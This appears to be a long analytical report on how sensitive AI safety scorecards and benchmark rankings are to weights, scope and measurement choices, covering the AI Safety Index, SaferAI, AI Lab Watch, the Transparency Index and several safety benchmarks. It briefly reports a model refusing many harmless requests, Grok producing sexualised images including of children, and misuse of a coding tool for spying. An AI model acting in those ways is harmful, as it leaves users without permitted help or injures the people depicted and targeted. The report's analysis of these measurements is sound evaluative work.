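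| Model | Business | Reliability | Overall, 70/20/10 | Overall, 50/40/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 |
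| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 |

The test has five steps:

1. List the weights that a reasonable critic might defend, preferably before seeing what they do to the order. Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried 50/40/10 and business alone.
2. Find the pairs in which one entry is at least as good on every indicator. No set of weights can reverse these unless a weight is negative.
3. For each remaining pair, calculate the weight at which the two entries swap places. Gemini leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.042 on business and trails by 0.080 on reliability. If continuity stays at 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes once reliability has more than about 31% of the weight.
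4. Recalculate the ranking with each set of weights and record the range of ranks for every entry. A large index needs many random sets of weights drawn from a plausible range.
5. Repeat the exercise with other scaling methods, other combining rules and other treatments of missing data, and with each indicator left out in turn. This shows which choice moves the ranks most.

Under all three sets of weights, the top four models and the last one kept their places, and only Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped. Raghuvanshi and colleagues could have drawn a stronger conclusion from Step 2, that these places would hold under any positive weights, because the top four are in the same order on business and on reliability and Muse Spark is last on both. The two indicators correlate at about 0.90 across the seven models, so the weights have little effect on the order.

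The weights matter more when the systems are compared with people. Human experts scored 0.708 overall, just ahead of DeepSeek, because they were much more reliable. On business alone, they scored 0.599 to DeepSeek's 0.614. Their lead also depends on which attempts count, since using the earliest completed attempt at each task lowers the human average to 0.656, below Opus.

Adeleke and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 47 combinations of scaling, weights and combining rules. Norway stayed first throughout its published range, while China, ranked 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, from 48th to 79th. The published ranges span an average of about six places for the top ten countries, 11 for the middle 15 and three for the bottom ten.

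Equal weights moved countries more than random weights did. Equal weights raised civil society's share from 10% to 33% and cut government policy's from 60% to 33%, while the random weights stayed closer to the published ones.

The published ranges understate the possible movement. They come from 15 of the combinations, all using arithmetic means, and leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. They therefore exclude the geometric mean, which changed the ranking most. Adeleke and colleagues explain that the narrower set is easier to interpret and fits the index's own method, and that a geometric mean is harsh in a young field where many countries still score zero. That is a fair defence of using an arithmetic mean, but the ranges don't show how much the order depends on the assumption that good policies should make up for the absence of civil society.

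## How firm are the grades in the AI Safety Index?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a composite in which experts' judgment replaces part of the formula. The institute published enough of the Summer 2026 grades to test which companies' ranks depend on the weights. Comparing these grades with those from the previous edition, in December 2025, shows how far a company can move in half a year and how hard it is to explain the change.

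### From evidence sheets to an average

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including model documentation, policies, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, mostly about matters companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing rules and the testing of models used only in-house. Staff then sorted the evidence into sheets covering 37 indicators in six domains.

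The seven reviewers graded only the domains within their expertise. The institute defines the scale, from A+ to F, separately for each domain. In existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, a C means the company has a basic strategy and an F means it has no credible one. Because these standards are fixed, every company could in principle get an A. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

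The institute converts the letter grades to points, then averages them within each domain and finally across all six. An A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about a third of a point.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
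| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D− | No |

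The letter grades round down, so any score from 2.0 to just under 2.3 appears as a C. This can make a small change look important. OpenAI's overall score slipped from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July, and its grade in the table dropped from C+ to C, although the report's text still lists it as a C+.

The domains count equally, but each contains between four and ten indicators. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If reviewers gave equal weight to the indicators within each domain, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the overall score, and the four safety benchmarks in the current harms domain would make up 7.4%. Nobody outside the panel knows what weights the reviewers actually used.

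### Which places depend on the weights?

In every domain, each of the top three companies has a higher letter grade than any of the other six, so no set of positive domain weights could move Meta, or any company below it, into the top three.

Anthropic's first place is nearly as secure, because it leads in five of the six domains. OpenAI leads only in risk assessment, where both companies have a C+, so their scores there must differ by less than 0.4 points. With the other five domains weighted equally, OpenAI could come first only if risk assessment had at least 57% of the total weight.

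Meta's fourth place is less secure, because it has a D− in current harms while Z.ai and Alibaba each have a C−. To find where they swap places, we can convert the letters to points, give current harms a weight of w and divide the rest equally among the other five domains. Meta's average in those five is 1.12 and Alibaba's is 0.48:

Meta: 0.7w + 1.12(1 − w)

Alibaba: 1.7w + 0.48(1 − w)

The two are equal when w = 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or about 39%. Z.ai averages 0.34 in the other five domains and passes Meta when w is about 44%.

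Rounding makes both figures uncertain. Scores calculated from the letter grades give Z.ai 0.57 overall instead of the published 0.88, and Meta 1.05 instead of 1.32. The published overall scores fix the total of each company's six domain scores, and the letter grades limit the gap in current harms to between 0.7 and 1.3 points. Given these limits, the crossing is between 38% and 49% for both Alibaba and Z.ai.

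The current harms domain now has about 17% of the weight, but one could reasonably give it much more, since the institute describes it as the domain for demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments and processes. Giving it half the weight would put both Z.ai and Alibaba above Meta.

That reader would still be relying on an uneven comparison. Meta's model, Muse Spark, had no available results on the domain's four benchmarks, so reviewers had evidence on only five of the nine indicators. They praised Alibaba's benchmark results, but it is unknown how they treated Meta's missing ones. They also cited a $375 million penalty against Meta in New Mexico, though that verdict was about the safety of its platforms for children, not just its AI.

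Another test is to leave out one domain at a time. Even allowing for rounding, the top four companies keep their order whichever domain is left out, but the order below them is less stable. Without the current harms domain, xAI would average between 0.64 and 0.78, Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72, and Alibaba between 0.64 and 0.70, so xAI could rise from seventh to fifth.

### How much can one reviewer change?

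Changing the weights doesn't test whether another panel would give the same grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed or how many of the seven graded each domain.

The Future of Life Institute published the December edition's domain scores to two decimal places, which gives some idea of how firm the grades are. All eight scores in current harms are possible averages of three letter grades (Anthropic's 2.43, for example, is 7.3 ÷ 3), so probably only three of that edition's eight reviewers graded the domain, the minimum the institute then required. The description of the July method doesn't mention a minimum.

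One of the three reviewers can change a company's overall score by 0.06 by moving a single grade by a full letter. In December, that would have been enough to put Z.ai (1.12) ahead of xAI (1.17) for fourth place. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, but Fortune (2025) still listed the five companies in order.

The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba in July is even smaller, and the two are effectively tied. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba's grade from F to D−, its overall score would rise by about 0.02, probably enough to pass Z.ai.

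Discretion can also lead reviewers to apply an indicator more strictly to one company than to another. The July edition added an indicator on military use of AI. According to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic, criticising its Pentagon work and a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Yet xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence work, and Mistral gets 10–15% of its revenue from it. The reviewers may have considered those companies' defence work, but the published comments give no sign that they did.

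### Practice or disclosure?

The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes nothing may get the same grade as one that never tests them.

The clearest example is the score for the quality of whistleblowing policies. Staff rate each company from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously, and give zero where they find no information. Google DeepMind has no public policy but described its rules in the survey, and it scored 5.6, about the same as Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), which both publish theirs. A company that gave its employees the same protection as Google DeepMind would score zero if it neither published its rules nor answered the survey.

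Google DeepMind and Anthropic shared details of their whistleblowing policies, which the institute listed in December as an improvement in governance. This gave outsiders more information, but the policies themselves may not have changed.

Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate in governance, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. The panel looked beyond documents when it had evidence of conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored a fairly good 4.7, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, who faces fines of $50,000 for each breach.

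One of the ten indicators in information sharing is whether a company answers the survey. With equal weights, moving from the worst to the best possible mark on that indicator would raise the overall score by 0.07, seven times the gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which did not. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for declining to cooperate with the institute or for disagreeing with its policy position.

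In both editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Meta did not answer in December but did in July, and moved into the top five. xAI answered in December but not in July, and dropped out. A small change in scores could have broken this pattern, because fifth and sixth place were only 0.02 points apart in December and 0.01 in July. The pattern also doesn't show that answering raises a grade, since companies with good practices have more reason to answer.

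The evidence sheets may also contain a mix-up. Alibaba's entry on safety incidents includes a detailed account of emergency plans and drills. The account is attributed to the company survey, but Alibaba did not answer that survey. Z.ai did, and the institute lists incident response among Z.ai's strengths. If the account belongs to Z.ai, reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's work. The two companies are so close that even a small error like this could change their order.

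### Different laws, models and records

Companies also operate under different laws. Voluntary safety commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies respond more to regulations, official standards and draft rules. A panel that looked only for voluntary commitments would miss much of what constrains a Chinese company.

To remedy this, the institute summarises the relevant Chinese rules in the evidence for each domain. It introduced these summaries in December and kept them in July, when it also expanded its notes on European and American rules. The notes describe what the law requires but don't specify how much credit reviewers should give for it.

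This matters most where a company's practices result from the law. China requires labels on AI-generated content, so Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all have watermarking, while OpenAI has developed a method for text but not released it. But China has no binding national rules for assessing the most extreme AI risks and no legal framework for protecting AI whistleblowers, so its companies get little help from the law in risk assessment or governance.

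Whether legal compliance deserves credit depends on what we want to know. A label protects the public just as well when the law requires it, but it is then weak evidence of how the company behaves when nobody forces it to act. The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. The same increasingly applies to Western companies, several of which published fuller safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached.

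A company's grades may also draw on evidence about several models. The July evidence on xAI's risk assessment concerns Grok 4.1, its watermarking evidence concerns Grok 4.2, and all four benchmarks tested Grok 4.3. Some of the evidence for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from a report on Gemini 3 Pro. Combining evidence this way is reasonable for judging a company's habits, but a buyer can't assume that the grades apply to the model on sale. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

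The incident records are even harder to compare. OpenAI's entry includes deaths that families blame on ChatGPT. Mistral's describes an attack on Mistral itself, in which hackers stole its source code. Anthropic's includes a spying campaign that misused its coding tool. Anthropic detected and reported that campaign itself, so a company that monitored misuse less closely might have had fewer incidents on its record.

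### Why did xAI fall from fourth to seventh?

xAI fell three places partly because Meta improved. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, so xAI would have slipped to fifth even if it had kept its December score of 1.17. xAI lost the other two places because its own score fell to 0.65, below Z.ai and Alibaba.

That fall of 0.52 in the overall score equals a total of about 3.15 points across the six domains. The July domain scores are available only as letter grades, but those grades limit how much xAI could have lost in each domain.

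| Domain | December score | July grade | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.18 | D− | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Current harms | 0.57 | F | 0.6 at most |
| Safety frameworks | 1.50 | D | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Existential safety | 0.40 | F | 0.4 at most |
| Governance | 1.20 | F | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | D | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Changed indicators can explain only a little of this. Both new indicators, on major incidents and military use, belong to the current harms domain, where xAI had only 0.57 points to lose. Its rivals' scores in that domain also changed, so a fairer check uses every company's December score there. xAI would then score at most 0.75 overall, which might put it level with Z.ai (0.71 to 0.76) but still below Alibaba (0.78 or more). On this estimate, the changes in current harms scores lowered xAI by one place at most.

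This also means that some of the worst new evidence about xAI's conduct had little effect on its score. The July sheet cites estimates that xAI's chatbot, Grok, created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children. The company's grade in that domain was already an F, the lowest possible grade.

Not answering the survey probably lowered xAI's scores, but it is unclear by how much. With equal weights, losing every possible mark for survey engagement would lower its information sharing score by 0.43 points, at most half of what xAI lost there. Its governance score also fell by at least half a point, although the evidence was nearly the same. Staff reused xAI's December answers on whistleblowing, so the reviewers still had them, and the main new fact in the governance sheet was SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February.

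DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, lost 0.55 points overall, slightly more than xAI. It lost 0.7 to 1.0 points in information sharing and at least 0.4 in governance. A score can therefore fall as xAI's did even when a company's survey participation doesn't change. But Alibaba, which also answered neither survey, lost only 0.11 points overall, and two companies are too few to estimate how much not answering lowers a score.

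Some of the criticism does concern xAI's practices. Reviewers found no results on whether its model could automate AI research and nobody with defined authority to act when a model crossed a danger threshold. But in December the institute had counted xAI's newly published safety framework as progress, while noting that the framework did not make clear how crossing a threshold would lead to action. Part of the lower grade may therefore reflect the panel judging a known weakness more strictly.

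Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost no more than 0.07 points each, while Z.ai lost 0.24, and xAI and DeepSeek lost more than half a point. The panel may have become harsher towards companies with little evidence of safety work, or those companies may have fallen behind. Having both panels grade the same evidence would help to distinguish between these explanations.

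### The case for grading disclosure, and the objections

The Future of Life Institute has a good reason to reward openness. Competition may favour profit over safety, and the institute wants to counter this by making companies' practices visible and comparable, so that poor practices damage a company's reputation. Outsiders can't check a private whistleblowing policy, which may hide restrictive terms. On this view, disclosure is part of responsible conduct because it lets other people find faults.

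The institute also treats participation as an achievement in itself. Cumming (2025), announcing the December edition, called the five companies' survey answers a win for transparency. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that taking part shows companies care.

This justifies having a domain for information sharing. It is less clear that missing information should also count as zero in other domains. The best defence is that a company could otherwise hide a bad policy and be treated as average. But the grade then measures what a company has disclosed rather than what it does. The institute also cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that gives a detailed but false answer could therefore score higher than one that has a good policy but doesn't disclose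 it.

Openness may also be the easiest way to improve a grade. The Future of Life Institute lists steps companies could take to raise their scores with fairly modest effort. For Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the first is to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. Publication would help by giving outsiders commitments to enforce. But on the same page, the institute criticises leading companies' published frameworks for sometimes lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to act.

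Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts. Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so its customers can add their own safeguards. The objection has some merit because benchmarks that test only the model don't measure those safeguards. The index also checks whether a company prevents users from training the safeguards out of its models, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights.

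Open weights don't explain Mistral's position, though. Z.ai also releases its best model's weights, and it ranks fifth with a C− in current harms. Releasing weights can also help a company, since the evidence sheets list it as an advantage for privacy and outside research. Most of Mistral's failing grades are in domains where it has published little, such as risk assessment, and it could publish more without closing its models.

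Other companies have said little about the method. After the December edition, Google DeepMind gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) a general statement about continuing to improve safety, and xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies". One of the July reviewers was more useful, objecting that the current harms domain does not fully represent current harm. The institute agrees that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate current harm, and plans to cover more kinds.

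Axios also raises the concern that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its worries. A panel with other views might well have given higher grades, so the top grade of C+ partly reflects who was marking. The companies' ranking depends less on the reviewers' views. If existential safety, the domain most closely tied to those views, were removed, every company would keep its place, except that Z.ai and Alibaba might swap.

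## Why do different scorecards rank the same developers differently?

Two raters can score the same company differently because they cover different topics (scope), score the same topic differently (measurement), or give the topics different importance (weight). Researchers who study corporate sustainability ratings use these terms.

Suppose rater X gives an AI developer 80 for testing and 40 for security, and weights the two equally. Rater Y gives it 60 for testing and 40 for security, and counts testing three times as heavily as security. Y also gives it 90 for research, a topic X leaves out, and research makes up 20% of Y's total. We can get from X's score to Y's by changing one thing at a time:

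X's score: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60

With Y's mark for testing: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50

With Y's weights too: 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55

With research added: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 90 = 62

The difference in measurement lowers the score by 10 points, the difference in weights raises it by 5, and the difference in scope raises it by 7. These nearly cancel, so the final scores are only two points apart. The points attributed to each difference depend on the order in which we make the changes. If we changed the weights before the mark for testing, the weights would add 10 points and measurement would take off 15.

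In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) applied this kind of analysis to six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories and calculated each agency's score for each company in each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings. To avoid the problem of order, they used one set of weights for both agencies in a pair when calculating how much differences in measurement contributed.

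Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in scope for 38% and differences in weight for only 6%. For example, two agencies might both rate labour practices, but one might use staff turnover and the other court cases. Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its marks in individual categories. The disagreement was substantial, with an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of five agencies in an earlier version of the study, according to MIT Sloan.

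### Three scorecards besides the AI Safety Index

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates these frameworks by comparing them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI Lab Watch (2025), a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, rates what companies are doing to prevent extreme risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates how much companies disclose about their main model, from its training data to its users.

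| | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Written safety commitments | Actions against extreme risks | Disclosure |
| Evidence | Safety frameworks only | Public information | Reports prepared by the company or the index's team |
| Criteria | 65 | Seven categories | 100 yes-or-no indicators |
| Weights | Four dimensions at 25% each | 27% for risk assessment down to 6% for planning | One point per indicator |
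| Date | Frameworks from 2025 | July 2025 | Models chosen in May 2025, results published in December |
| Highest scores | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24% | Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 |
| Lowest scores | Cohere 8% | DeepSeek 1% | xAI and Midjourney 14 |

SaferAI scores each criterion from 0% to 100% and marks down vague wording such as "may consider". One researcher scored each criterion and two others reviewed the scores. SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for every score, so readers can check the scores. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. A framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to fit SaferAI's criteria well.

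AI Lab Watch depends mostly on one person's judgment. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitted that he did not feel great about the numbers and described the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing.

The Transparency Index has the most mechanical scoring. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, disagreed on 138, and settled those by discussion. Its evidence is less uniform, because seven companies wrote their own reports while the index's team compiled the other six with help from an AI agent. The companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points and the others 25, though companies with more to disclose may be more willing to write a report. All 13 could respond to their initial scores,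 and scores rose by an average of almost ten points at that stage. Google finished only six points ahead of OpenAI, so the effort a company's staff put into responding could affect its rank.

### The same five companies

Only five companies appear in all three scorecards. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers them.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
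|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 27% (1) | 46 (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 17% (3) | 35 (3) | 2.28 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 21% (2) | 41 (2) | 2.01 (3) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 5% (4) | 31 (4) | 1.32 (4) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | 3% (5) | 14 (5) | 0.65 (5) |

Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in every column, but the order of the three in between varies. AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index rank the five companies in the same order, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. SaferAI's ranking has a rank correlation of 0.7 with that order, and two random orderings would have a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time.

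Excluding the other companies hides some of the disagreement. Amazon appears in both SaferAI and the Transparency Index, and adding it lowers their rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.54. DeepSeek comes last in AI Lab Watch but scores one point higher than Meta in the Transparency Index, where it earns points for describing its model, its computing hardware and the size of its training data, but none for monitoring its model after release. Its higher place therefore reflects the index's wider scope and doesn't contradict AI Lab Watch's low rating of its safety work.

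Scope also largely explains why OpenAI and Google DeepMind swap places. AI Lab Watch gives credit for publishing safety research and for planning, and Google DeepMind does better on both. Without those two categories, OpenAI would lead by about 15.3 to 14.5. In the Transparency Index, Google does better on training data, access to the model and release information. If the index counted only its 17 indicators on safety disclosures (risks, mitigations and monitoring after release), OpenAI would rank first with 12 points, followed by Anthropic with 11, Google with 6, Meta with 3 and xAI with none.

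Weights matter much less, as they did for the ESG agencies. If AI Lab Watch gave all seven categories equal weight, the only change among its seven companies would be a tie between Meta and xAI. In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind would pass Meta if risk treatment, which covers the safeguards a company promises, had more than about 34% of the weight instead of 25%. But Meta leads by only one point, so scoring about three of the 65 criteria slightly differently could also reverse their order.

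AI Lab Watch, by contrast, puts Google DeepMind 16 points ahead of Meta. It gives Meta 1% for risk assessment, where it looks for tests for dangerous capabilities. SaferAI gives Meta 27% for risk analysis and evaluation, the second-highest score it gives in that dimension, because it looks for written risk limits and thresholds. Stelling and colleagues rank Meta higher than Google DeepMind, which they attribute to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, and to Google DeepMind more often using wording that leaves it discretion.

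We could call this a difference in measurement, since both raters score risk assessment, or a difference in scope, since one scores promises and the other scores tests. The label depends on how finely we draw the categories. The same is true of the ESG figures, where a single category can include both an indicator of whether a company has a policy and a count of incidents. With broader categories, some of the disagreement now classed as scope would be classed as measurement.

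There is also some evidence that the scorecards disagree about the frameworks themselves. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's four headings for its safety frameworks domain, and SaferAI gave the institute its underlying evidence. The institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, whereas SaferAI ranked Meta higher. However, the reviewers chose their own weights, and both companies had published new material by the time of the grading.

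A developer's rank can depend heavily on when it was scored. SaferAI scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute criticises the newer version for retreating from commitments to pause, and notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Meta scored 29 points lower than in the 2024 edition. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. The indicators had also changed, with 55 of the 100 new and only nine unchanged, so Meta's 29-point drop doesn't show how much less it disclosed.

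### Do safety benchmarks agree?

Benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because they can test the same models at about the same time. The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index reports four sets of benchmark results that the institute retrieved in May 2026. They come from HELM Safety, the six tests from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), AIR-Bench and TrustLLM. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break government rules or company policies. TrustLLM covers six areas, including privacy, fairness and truthfulness.

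The table gives the published averages, with ranks in brackets. Higher scores indicate greater safety, except in the last column, where lower scores do. Meta is missing because Muse Spark had no results. Some of these models are no longer their developers' newest.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 (3) | 0.86 (3=) | 0.62 (1) | 34.8 (1) |
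| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 (2) | 0.93 (2) | 0.58 (3=) | 42.3 (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 (4=) | 0.77 (6=) | 0.57 (5=) | 57.7 (6) |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 (4=) | 0.77 (6=) | 0.57 (5=) | 47.1 (3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 (7) | 0.78 (5) | 0.57 (5=) | 60.2 (7) |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 (6) | 0.94 (1) | 0.58 (3=) | 54.5 (4) |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 (1) | 0.86 (3=) | 0.60 (2) | 56.3 (5) |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 (8) | 0.40 (8) | 0.50 (8) | 69.3 (8) |

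Three different models come first on the four benchmarks. Mistral Large comes last on all of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are always in the top four. TrustLLM hardly separates the middle of the list, where six models score between 0.57 and 0.60.

Three of the averages need correcting before we calculate how well the rankings agree. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, the social bias test in HELM Safety, and its HELM average excludes that test. Including it would lower the average from 0.87 to 0.70. Random guessing among BBQ's three options would score about 0.33, so the zero probably comes from a fault in running or scoring the test. Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also well below guessing, but its average includes it.

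Gemini's published average on AIR-Bench is 0.77, but its scores on the benchmark's four parts range from 0.81 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.83, so 0.77 cannot be their average. Qwen has no result for the CAIS test of attacks on agents, where six of the other seven models scored worse than their own average. If we drop that test for every model, Qwen falls from fifth to seventh.

The next table compares the published rankings with corrected ones. The corrected rankings exclude BBQ and the agent test for every model and use 0.83 for Gemini on AIR-Bench.

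| Pair of benchmarks | Rank correlation, as published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety and AIR-Bench | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| HELM Safety and TrustLLM | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| HELM Safety and CAIS | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| AIR-Bench and TrustLLM | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| AIR-Bench and CAIS | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| TrustLLM and CAIS | 0.74 | 0.48 |

After the corrections, the average correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.44. With eight models, a correlation must be about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of the corrected pairs reaches that. The published agreement also depends heavily on Mistral, without which the average of the published correlations would be 0.49. These benchmarks agree fairly well on which model is worst but provide little support for a detailed ranking.

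GLM 5.1 ranks first on AIR-Bench, where refusing is always right, but scores only 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM that penalises models for refusing harmless requests. Refusing too readily would produce this pattern, but it may not be the whole explanation, because GLM also had the lowest score of the eight models, 0.81, on HELM's plainly unsafe requests.

Qwen refused all or nearly all of those plainly unsafe requests, but it scored 99.5 on the CAIS test of whether models refuse dangerous virology questions, where 100 is the worst possible score. Grok scored 43.9 on the same test. Someone worried about biological weapons would therefore rank Grok well above Qwen, while HELM Safety ranks Qwen first.

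Even if the benchmarks had agreed closely, they might all have been measuring capability or a general readiness to refuse instead of safety. The institute values the CAIS tests because they correlate weakly with capability, so some disagreement with the other benchmarks may be a good sign.

### Agreement between raters who share sources

Agreement between scorecards is also weaker evidence when they draw on the same work. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's headings and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research for its research indicator. If indicators are weighted equally, that domain and indicator make up about a fifth of a company's overall grade. The index's own reviewers give the grades, so only the criteria and evidence are shared. But if SaferAI had overlooked a passage in a company's framework, those reviewers might overlook it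 too.

The effect of shared errors can be calculated. If n raters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent raters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Four raters whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6, independent raters. Nobody knows how strongly errors correlate across these scorecards.

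The AI Safety Index ranks the five companies in the same order when we remove the safety frameworks and existential safety domains, which contain the borrowed material. This holds even after allowing for rounding in the published grades. Direct borrowing therefore doesn't explain the order, and the index provides some separate support for putting Anthropic first and xAI last.

Even if no scorecard borrowed from another, the four would not be fully independent, because they all rely mainly on what companies have published or chosen to tell the raters. A company that documents its work thoroughly could therefore rise in all four without being any safer. The raters may also share a general opinion of each company, which could affect individual marks as it did among the ESG agencies. To test whether the scorecards are right, we would need evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' own accounts,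 such as an inspection of their testing records.

### When raters should disagree

Two raters may disagree and both be right if they are answering different questions. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a regulator enforcing that law needs to know exactly what the company has promised. SaferAI's ratings help with that, but they give credit for a promise whether or not the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. An engineer deciding where to work would care more about that failure, and AI Lab Watch comes closer to answering the engineer's question.

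Stelling and colleagues conclude that their ratings complement the other scorecards rather than contradict them. That is reasonable for Meta, which scored 21% in their ratings and 5% in AI Lab Watch, because the two raters looked at different things. The explanation would not hold if two raters read the same version of a framework, claimed to measure the same commitments and still ranked the companies in opposite orders. At least one of them would then be wrong, or the evidence would be too weak to support a ranking.

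Making every rater use the same method would remove much of the disagreement, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings. They argue that a standard would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage better methods. They also report that the ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement, especially about how ESG scores relate to stock returns. AI safety scorecards have no similar record of outcomes to test them against, so a standard method would be harder to justify and its mistakes harder to notice.

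## In what form is a safety ranking worth publishing?

The best argument for ranking AI systems is that buyers and officials have no other common way to compare them. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that companies describe their safeguards in their own terms and usually compare a new model with their previous one. This comparison shows whether the model improved, but not whether a competitor's is better defended. FAR.AI also hopes that public comparison will push companies with weak safeguards to copy defences that others already use. The form of publication matters because the same results can support a sound conclusion or a misleading one.

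### A gap too large to explain away

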